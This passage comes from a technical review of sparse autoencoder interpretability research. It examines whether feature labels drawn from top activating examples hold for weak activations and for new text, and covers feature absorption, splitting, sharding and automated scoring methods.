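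Whether this is a problem depends on how the feature is used. Steering a model needs only the top of the range, so a name taken from the top examples is good enough. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. An alarm is different because it can also respond to weaker activations. The same paper describes a feature for errors in code. According to the post, a system that shut down a model whenever this feature fired would react to a lot of text without any errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let some real errors through.

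Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and they didn't expect very weak ones to mean much. They also observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the post similarly replied that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, though it still does some harm. The commenter suggested judging a feature's name by the share of the feature's total activation that it fits, not by the share of its firings.

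### Counting firings or adding up activation

A constructed feature shows how much difference this makes. It fires 40,000 times. Its label fits 2,000 of those firings, which have an average strength of 8, and the other 38,000 have an average strength of 1. So the label fits 5% of the firings, but its share of the total activation is

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 8}{2{,}000 \times 8 + 38{,}000 \times 1} = \frac{16{,}000}{54{,}000} \approx 30\%$$

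Weighting by strength makes the label look six times better, but 70% of the activation still falls on text that the label doesn't fit. More generally, if a label fits a share $p$ of the firings, and those firings are $r$ times as strong as the rest on average, its share of the total activation is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}$$

This reaches one half when $r = (1-p)/p$, which is 19 for a label that fits 5% of firings and 9 for one that fits 10%. If under 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings are about the bridge, those firings must be, on average, more than nine times as strong as the others to make up half of the total. This is quite possible, since most of the weak firings could be close to zero, but we can't tell from the post's estimate.

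The table divides the constructed feature's firings into five bands. The last column uses each band's average strength for every firing in that band.

| Activation | Firings | Firings that fit the label | Share of firings | Share of total activation | Share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3% | 20.0% | 52.7% |
| 6–8 | 600 | 600 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| 4–6 | 700 | 200 | 1.75% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
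| 2–4 | 1,500 | 0 | 3.75% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 0–2 | 36,000 | 0 | 90% | 57.4% | 14.5% |

An ordinary histogram of activations plots the share of firings, so a huge bar at the weak end dominates it. An expected-value plot multiplies the height of each bar by its activation level, which gives the share of total activation. The weighted bars, divided by the number of tokens in the corpus, add up to the feature's average (or "expected") activation, which gives the plot its name. Bricken and colleagues took the plot from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues and used it for their strength-weighted check of the Arabic-script feature. That was an easy case, because most of the firings were on Arabic text even by simple count. The plot is more informative for features like the Golden Gate Bridge one, where a simple count may give a bad result.

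Multiplying by the activation assumes that a firing of strength 8 matters eight times as much as one of strength 1. This matches how far the SAE's reconstruction moves when the feature is removed, since that distance is proportional to the activation. Squaring the activation is also reasonable, because reconstruction error uses squared distance. The stronger firing then counts 64 times as much, the label in the table covers 71% of the total, and the weakest 90% of firings cover only 14.5%. This may partly explain why zeroing weak activations increases reconstruction error so little. The label's share is therefore 5%, 30% or 71%, depending on what one wants to explain.

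An alarm that went off at every firing in the table would be wrong 95% of the time. A threshold of 4 would keep all 2,000 correct firings and raise precision to 80%. A threshold of 6 would raise precision to 100% but lose 200 of the correct firings. Adding "above 6" can therefore turn "fires on the Golden Gate Bridge" from a bad description of a feature into a good one.

A commenter on the 2024 post suggested hiding every activation below about half of the feature's maximum. The post also raises the question of how often a token has any feature that strong, because this determines how much of the model's activity would stay visible. If only a tenth of firings were strong enough to interpret, the Claude dictionaries' average of under 300 active features per token would fall to under 30.

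### Equal-width intervals and deciles

One way to sample weaker examples is to divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into intervals of equal width, like the five bands in the table. Another is to rank the firings by strength and divide them into deciles, which are ten groups of equal size. For the constructed feature, each decile holds 4,000 firings. The top decile contains every firing above 2, and the other nine all lie between 0 and 2.

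The choice between equal-width intervals and deciles greatly affects how accurate the label looks. With ten examples from each of the five equal-width intervals, about 23 of the 50 will fit the label, while with ten from each decile, only about 5 of the 100 will. Deciles represent typical firings accurately, but they put strengths of 2 and 10 in the same group, so they can't show where in that range the label starts to fit. Equal-width intervals show this well, but they make the label look right almost half the time when it is right for one firing in twenty.

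The examples in Anthropic's feature browser come from evenly spaced intervals. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes printing each interval's share of the firings next to its examples, which would let readers weight the intervals correctly. In the constructed case, the label fits everything in the top two intervals, which hold 4.5% of the firings, and 29% of the next interval, which holds 1.75%. Together these give the correct total of 5% of all firings.

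If a feature fires on only a few different tokens, one plot can show its whole activation range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots how often each token occurs in each activation range. One of its features fires only on apostrophes, whether weakly or strongly, so its strongest examples do represent the rest. They still don't show that the feature misses some apostrophes. The paper compares this feature with the single entry of the model's residual-stream vector that best represents apostrophes. That entry carries different information in different activation ranges.

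### A blinded rating across the whole range

Bricken and colleagues felt that their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, so for their human evaluation they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal-width intervals and sampled uniformly from them. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored the intervals blind, judging each against a hypothesis about the unit as a whole. His rubric covered his confidence in the hypothesis, how well the activations fitted it, how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fitted it, and specificity.

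Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval got 12 points, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron got 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Intervals with stronger activations fitted their hypotheses better.

This is good evidence that the advantage of features over neurons doesn't come only from looking at top examples, but it is weaker evidence about the typical firing. The intervals have equal widths but can contain very different numbers of firings, so the median score across intervals can differ from the median across firings. In the constructed example, 90% of the firings fall into one of the five bands, but scoring each band once would give that band only a fifth of the weight. A feature could score 12 in most of its intervals and still fit badly most of the time it fires.

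The study was also small. Its only rater was an author, and he scored an average of 2.5 intervals per unit. The rubric includes output tokens, so a score of 12 doesn't come from the inputs alone. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the low activations may contain some undetected polysemanticity.

### How much of the effect comes from the top?

Weighting by strength is only a guess about how much each firing matters. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured it directly in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the network on 50,000 photographs, and recorded how the result for each photograph changed. The neuron's impact on a photograph is

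$$I = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc} - \Delta L}{2}$$

where $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the neuron's contribution to accuracy on that photograph, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and $\Delta L$ is its contribution to the loss, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive $I$ means that the neuron helps. They then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of its total impact came from the top of the list, counting help and harm alike. The table gives averages over all neurons, with the last column worked out from the other two.

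| Photographs included | Share of photographs | Share of total impact | Impact per photograph, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

A strong activation matters more than an average one, as defenders of top examples claim, but the strongest activations are so few that together they account for very little of a neuron's impact. MILAN, an earlier method for describing neurons, uses only the top 15 images, which account for about 0.25% of the average neuron's impact. The impact is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

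These percentages don't carry over directly to SAE features in a language model. An SAE feature is already zero on nearly every token, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. If it fires on one token in 1,000, the top 0.1% of tokens must account for all of its impact. A fair comparison would rank only the tokens on which the feature fires and measure how much of the impact comes from the strongest 1% or 10% of them.

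Bricken and colleagues found some evidence in a one-layer language model. Setting the Arabic-script feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, both where the feature had been near its maximum and where it had been at about half that. The changes were larger near the maximum, as expected in a one-layer model, where the expected-value plot also roughly shows a feature's effect.

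For deeper models they have only two partial arguments: much of the computation runs through linear pathways, and a feature's effect must shrink to zero as its activation does. Neither argument rules out a later layer that reacts as strongly to an activation of 2 as to an activation of 8. If that happened with the constructed feature, the many weak firings could easily outweigh the few strong ones.

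The commenter on the 2024 post also raised the possibility that a model represents something like deception through the weak activations of several features with other names, so that only the combination matters. As evidence against this, the commenter cited an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues suppressed the code-error feature and the model then predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. But they held the feature at minus five times its maximum, far outside its natural range. A better test would set a feature to zero only where it fires weakly, then only where it fires strongly, and compare the total change in the model's predictions.

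Weak activations can also have their own clear pattern. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal-width bands and plotted which image classes appeared in each. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that use only the top images miss the response to dog-like animals. Neuron 140 changes less. It responds to birds throughout its range, but the kind of bird varies with activation strength.

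To address this, they describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. For neuron 136, the sum includes terms for snowmobiles, skis and sleds. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Even a correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86% of the variance unexplained.

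### What causes the weak firings?

Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of weak, badly fitting activations without choosing between them. Each would have different observable effects, so it should often be possible to tell them apart.

The activation may reflect how strongly the text so far suggests the concept. A weak activation would make sense for "the red suspension bridge", which could mean the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding "in San Francisco" should then raise the activation, and adding "in Lisbon", which has a similar bridge, should bring it close to zero. Among corpus passages that are ambiguous where the feature fires, the share that turn out to be about the Golden Gate Bridge should also rise steadily with the activation.

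Or the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. In that case, adding context that makes a passage clearly about Alcatraz won't stop the feature from firing, because Alcatraz is still related to the Golden Gate Bridge. The activation should increase with how closely the passage relates to the bridge, which human raters could score without seeing the activations. A median rubric score of 0 is evidence against this explanation for most of the feature's firings, but the explanation could still be right for mid-range activations.

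Sometimes the description of a feature is too narrow. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. "Transit infrastructure" doesn't cover the through-holes, but "ways through or across something" would cover the whole list. Similarly, most of the DNA feature's apparent errors came from a definition of DNA that was too strict. A researcher can test a revised description by writing it from half of the weak firings and checking it on the other half.

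Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction the autoencoder should have learned. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees and the feature tilts towards one unrelated concept. Ignoring the encoder's threshold, text with the right concept at strength 10 gives an activation of $10 \cos 10° \approx 9.8$, and text with the unrelated concept at the same strength gives $10 \sin 10° \approx 1.7$. The top examples will show only the right concept, but if the unrelated concept is 19 times as common, 95% of the firings will be on the unrelated concept.

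If an error of this kind is present and researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different starting point, the strong examples should stay the same while the weak ones come from different text. The Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' second model fits this prediction fairly well, since it closely matches the original at high activations but is more specific between 0 and 1. However, they had also retrained the language model, which could account for the difference.

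The language model itself may also cause weak firings. When feature directions overlap in superposition, several unrelated features that are active together can push the activation vector slightly towards the Golden Gate Bridge direction. Weak firings with this cause should look like a random mixture. Researchers can also add up how much each of the other features active on the token contributes along the bridge feature's encoder direction. If the sum is enough to make the feature fire, nothing in the text needs to be related to the bridge.

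Real polysemanticity should instead produce a second pattern that is recognisable on its own and comes back after retraining. Removing the weak firings should also affect the model's output on that second pattern. Neuron 136 is a good candidate, although even its two patterns may be connected, because sled dogs often appear in snow.

For a neuron, a slight angle and polysemanticity are the same thing, and retraining an autoencoder won't change what the neuron responds to. But an SAE feature may respond to a second pattern only because the dictionary was too small to give each pattern its own feature. Training a larger dictionary on the same activations would test this. If the dogs and the snow end up in separate features, the mixture came from the autoencoder.

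## Does the pattern hold on new text?

A description written from one corpus can fail on new text because the feature may respond to a different pattern or stay at zero on text that fits the description.

### One neuron, several corpora

Concern about the first problem goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. From each of four datasets, the researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. Annotators recorded any patterns they found in these lists. They also read random sets of sentences as a baseline, because people can find a theme in almost any short list.

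A neuron could seem to encode a single simple concept in one dataset, but it often seemed to encode a different one in another. Neuron 221, for example, showed different patterns in three of the datasets. On average, the annotators found 2.5 patterns per neuron, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have had one. Directions that combine several neurons had the same problem.

One cause is that each dataset contains only a small part of the range of sentences possible in English. Another is that BERT tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often similar to each other and share a theme. Suppose a neuron's value varies gradually across hundreds of topics. On a question-and-answer site, the topic with the highest value might be exam dates, and in an encyclopedia it might be film plots. The top-activating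 sentences from each source would have a clear theme, but the neuron may not encode either one. Annotators' mistakes also account for some of the patterns.

The study distinguishes three kinds of concept. A direction detects a global concept in all kinds of text, a dataset-level concept only within one dataset, and a local concept only within a small group of similar sentences, such as those at the top of the list. The top twenty examples from one corpus look the same in all three cases. Checking weaker activations from that corpus can show that a concept is local, but showing that it is dataset-level requires a second corpus.

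Pooling several corpora helps. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, searched 82 million sentences from six sources for those that most strongly activate each entry of BERT's internal vectors. For one entry, 82.2% of the top 10,000 sentences came from social media, which supplied only 2.4% of the pool. Frequent words for this entry include "lol", "haha" and "twitter". Someone who searched only Wikipedia would have described this entry without seeing any of the social media text.

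But a pooled list mostly shows whichever source produces the highest values, not whether the same entry follows another pattern within Wikipedia. The ranking method may also have favoured social media. Oba and colleagues averaged each entry over all the tokens in a sentence. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short sentences are more likely to reach the extremes. For six of the eight entries they present, the top sentences average between 3.5 and 8.1 words, compared with 18.9 for the whole pool.

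*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less exposed to the illusion, partly because its examples come from the Pile, a large collection of varied datasets. Each set of top examples drew on at least two of these. This is a fairly weak check, since two datasets can be very similar. The paper also acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Listing the top examples separately for each dataset would be a better test and would need no extra runs of the model.

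### The same sentence in two alphabets

A new corpus changes many things at once, including topic, style and sentence length. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed only the script by using Serbian, which has two alphabets in everyday use, Latin and Cyrillic. A program can convert one into the other without losing anything, so both versions of a sentence have the same words, word order and meaning.

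Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. For each sentence he added a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. He ran the texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. He then compared pairs of texts by calculating the Jaccard index (intersection over union) of their active features.

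| What differs between the two texts | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| The same, with unrelated meanings | 0.13 |

If each text activates 22 features, an index of 0.73 means the two texts share about 19, 0.39 means about 12, and 0.13 means about 5. Many features therefore seem to follow meaning across languages, and changing only the alphabet has the smallest effect.

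Karne then tested individual features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, keeping only those whose Neuronpedia description named a topic or meaning. If such a description is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often features failed to do so.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
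|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases. Karne acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because he had selected features that fired on both the English and Russian versions of the same sentences. Comparing the Serbian versions in Latin and Cyrillic script is fairer, since neither was used to select the features. The two scripts showed no clear difference at layer 16, but at layer 53 the features missed the Cyrillic version 35% more often than the Latin one (95% confidence interval 23% to 48%).

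One feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Other features failed on Latin-script Serbian instead, such as one for "diseases and conditions" that missed only that version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. English makes up roughly 40–45% of web pages, Russian 6–7% and Serbian under 0.3%, and Serbian appears more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. This fits the order of the miss rates, though he did not vary the training data to test it. Tokenisation is another possible cause, because the Cyrillic versions take about 15% more tokens. The difference in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, but that result is for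 whole sets of features averaged over all layers, so token count could still have a larger effect on the miss rates at layer 53.

A miss here also means only that the feature had zero activation on the last token. The "Olympic athletes" feature could have fired on the skier's name and stopped before the end of the sentence. Karne also did not examine whether a more general feature fires when a specific one misses. The results are therefore better evidence that the descriptions are too broad than that the model loses the meaning of text written in Cyrillic.

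### Searching a corpus for text that fits

To find a feature's misses, researchers need text that fits its description, and for a concept like "brain sciences" a reader has to identify that text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this for the four features highlighted in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each concept, Claude rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted how many activated the feature on at least one token.

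The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give enough data. The other three features did not fire on most of the snippets that fitted their descriptions. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage Claude rated 10, on how proteins in scar tissue inhibit the growth of nerve fibres. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit infrastructure feature missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines. These failures are hard to dismiss because one active token in 128 was enough for a snippet to count as active.

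Other features in the dictionaries fired on more of the snippets, but often had looser meanings. The one that responded most to brain science snippets seems to detect experimental methods in studies of human subjects. The best was a feature for the history of tourist attractions, which fired on every snippet rated 9 or above for tourist attractions. The researchers also found features that fired on some of the text that the original features missed, including one that fires close to the word "brain", where the original feature often doesn't. They concluded that one feature's misses are weak evidence of how well the whole dictionary represents a topic.

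The results also depend on the wording of the concept. Claude looked for "discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", which is broad. If the feature detects something narrower, such as popular writing about the brain, the scar-tissue passage shouldn't count as a miss.

### Sensitivity on generated text

Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. Their method works as follows:

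1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages that activate the feature. Ten are its strongest examples, and the other five are a random sample in which stronger activations are more likely to appear. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. Show the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind, with the token that should activate the feature marked.
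3. Run the new texts through the original model and record whether the feature fires.
4. Divide the number of texts on which it fires by ten. The result is the feature's sensitivity.

In early trials, the researchers also gave the writing model an automatically generated description of the feature. The new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

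The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues nonetheless say that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for each feature. If a feature fires on 70% of suitable texts, it has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, assuming the texts are independent. Some of the 82 features probably fire more often than their scores indicate. The 23 lowest scores are less likely to be due to chance, because even a feature that fires on half of suitable texts has only about a 5% chance of scoring 0.2 or less.

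A low score could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating examples. They rated only one of the failed texts as unrelated. The comparison is small, and at least one annotator was an author of the paper, but it's good evidence that unsuitable texts don't explain most of the failures.

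A low score doesn't fully show that the feature is at fault, because a person and a language model might both overlook what the feature detects. Suppose a feature fires on a closing square bracket only when a digit comes just before it. A reader given fifteen bracketed lists and citations might not notice the digits, and so would see no difference between "[sic]" and the rest. The feature would get a low score even though it detects its pattern perfectly.

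The generated texts rarely copied the activating examples. A generated text and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two activating examples and 4.3% for two generated texts. Similarity among the generated texts matters because ten similar texts test only a small part of what the feature might respond to.

### Larger dictionaries and more active features

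Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Tian and colleagues found averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. They found the same decline in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. Sensitivity also rose with L0, the number of features active on each token, which their plots label "sparsity" even though a higher L0 means less sparse activation.

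These averages cover only the features that passed two filters. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens, which excludes anything rarer than about one token in 133,000. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers cut them to short passages, which excludes many features that need a long context. The filters removed 51% of features from the dictionary with a width of 65,000 and 79% from the one with a width of one million. Tian and colleagues report that both trends remain after they control for how often features fire, but this can't show how the excluded features would have scored.

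Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, came to a different conclusion about both trends. They used paraphrases instead of new texts, and defined a feature's sensitivity as

$$S_i = \text{average over texts } x \text{ where } i \text{ fires of } P(i \text{ fires on a paraphrase of } x)$$

They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of K, the number of features that can be active at once. The table gives the average sensitivity of the autoencoders' rarer features at each setting.

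| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising K lowered sensitivity by 15 percentage points, while dictionary width had little effect. The cut-off at rank K seems to be the cause, because a small change in wording can push a borderline feature below it. One feature fell from rank 128, the last rank kept, to rank 155 on a paraphrase. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the activations closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

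The two studies disagree about whether allowing more features to be active at once (a higher K) helps or hurts sensitivity, probably because they test different activations. Tian and colleagues start mostly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues average over every text on which the feature fires. A higher K lets in more weak activations, which a paraphrase can easily remove. If this explanation is right, a feature could have high sensitivity near its maximum activation and low sensitivity overall, just as a description can fit strong activations but not weak ones.

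The largest dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment was also smaller than any in Gemma Scope, so the experiment doesn't show that width is harmless at a million features. When Huang and colleagues kept K at 64 and quadrupled the width of a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, the sensitivity of rarer features fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. Their "rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which would be fairly frequent in most dictionaries. They measured sensitivity on the average of a text's activation vectors, although the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens.

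Sensitivity can change on new text. For rarer features, the autoencoders with the largest K and width averaged a sensitivity of 0.585 on the first set of 148 sentence pairs, but 0.467 on a second set of 1,712 pairs. A score from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to how a feature will behave in another.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the autoencoder so that the features active on a text still ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. This raised sensitivity on the second set from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The training made little difference in Gemma-2-9B.

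### Feature absorption

Some misses come from the training objective. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAE features represent the first letter of a word. They found that feature 6510 in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but stays at zero on the word "short". Feature 1085, which detects "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

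This is feature absorption, which can occur when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. If we ignore the rest of the vector, the model's activation is $\mathbf{p}$ on other S-words and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ on "short". The autoencoder can represent these activations in two ways.

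| | Decoder directions | Features active on "short" | Cost $A$ on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | 2 | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| Absorbed | $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ | 1 | $\lVert \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} \rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the error term is zero either way. The absorbed version costs 0.59 less on every "short" and the same on every other S-word, so training favours it. The encoder only has to keep the S feature silent on "short", and the direction $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ does this:

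$$(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{p} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The decoder direction of the S feature is still exactly $\mathbf{p}$, so the feature adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction, although it fires only on S-words other than "short". A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its K places for another feature.

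Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data containing four known concepts. The autoencoder learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. But when one concept could occur only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing whenever the more specific concept was present, while the features for the two unrelated concepts were unaffected.

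In Gemma, the researchers also checked that feature 1085 carries the information about the letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicts the letter S. Feature 1085 lines up with this direction only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so its total contribution is similar. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction that matches the probe.

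To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but every feature for that letter misses. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect than any other. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

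This probably underestimates the effect, since it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the main feature fires weakly. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. Even so, absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in the same two cases, so absorption may explain part of their results. The link is only suggestive, because first letters are an unusual concept. Every word has one, so features for thousands of different words could absorb it.

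Researchers still use first letters to test new SAE designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is low, because a feature with perfect precision can pass while missing almost three quarters of the words that start with that letter.

### Splitting and sharding

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as a split.

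A split like this does little harm. Both features have a simple description, and a reader who sees only lower-case letters in the examples can guess that another feature fires on capitals. Absorption, by contrast, leaves an exception that a reader would not expect, as in "starts with S, except in the word *short*".

Zhang and Wang describe a third arrangement called feature sharding. Two features have nearly the same decoder direction, so they add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, but they fire in different contexts. Hypothetically, several features could all represent colour, each active only in a particular grammatical or social context.

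Their real example is a pair of features from a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on "the" or "The", and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical directions, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In the test text, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens. When the researchers added each decoder direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, the effects on the model's output were very similar.

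This pair also looks like an ordinary split, since articles and possessives both introduce a noun. Splitting and sharding overlap, but splitting is identified using a concept that a person has chosen, such as the letter L, while sharding is identified from decoder directions and needs no named concept.

Sharding and absorption also produce different activation patterns. Shards fire on largely separate tokens. With absorption, most tokens that activate the specific feature may also activate the general one, because the general feature can still fire on many of the specific cases. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. These percentages describe only firing patterns, so a pair that fits one still needs a closer look to confirm sharding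 or absorption.

### Why the examples look complete

The only sign of an absorbed word in a list of activating examples is that the word is missing. Suppose "short" makes up 1% of all S-words in a corpus. Even if the S feature fired on it normally, a random sample of 20 firings would leave it out 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$), so its absence is almost no evidence that the feature fails to fire on it. In a sample of 300 firings, the chance of leaving it out drops to 5%, but the reader would have to think of checking for "short" in particular. Thousands of other S-words would be missing too, most of them just because they're rare.

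Generated text has the same weakness. A set of ten new texts about S-words, each with one marked word drawn in the same proportions, would include "short" only about 10% of the time, so the S feature could easily get a sensitivity of 1. Chanin and colleagues found the gap because they started from a long list of words and a classifier that gave the right answer for each one.

Sharding is invisible for a different reason. The examples for feature 41902 all show "the", and "the definite article" correctly describes when it fires. New sentences containing "the" should activate it too. Its examples give no sign of feature 46571, so a researcher has to compare the decoder direction of 41902 with every other direction in the dictionary.

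The decoder directions can also show whether the whole dictionary has lost a concept that one feature misses. For each token, every active feature contributes its strength multiplied by the component of its decoder direction along the concept's direction, and the total is the sum of these contributions. On "short", feature 6510 contributes nothing, but feature 1085 contributes roughly the whole total. If the total had been close to zero, the dictionary as a whole would have failed to capture the first letter.

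## How can a reading of the examples be scored?

A description such as "closing square brackets" can be tested by using it to predict what the feature will do on new text. In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, reads activating examples and writes the description. Another, the judge, gets the description and some new passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature fires. A program then scores these predictions against the real activations. A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the judge applied it badly, or that the feature has no simple pattern to describe.

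EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, illustrates two kinds of bad description with a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, which makes recall low, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, which makes precision low. (EleutherAI uses the two terms the other way round.) A good test should score both descriptions lower than the right one.

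### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of these tests. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. The judge predicts an activation for every token in a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Predictions that are unrelated to the feature get a score of about 0.

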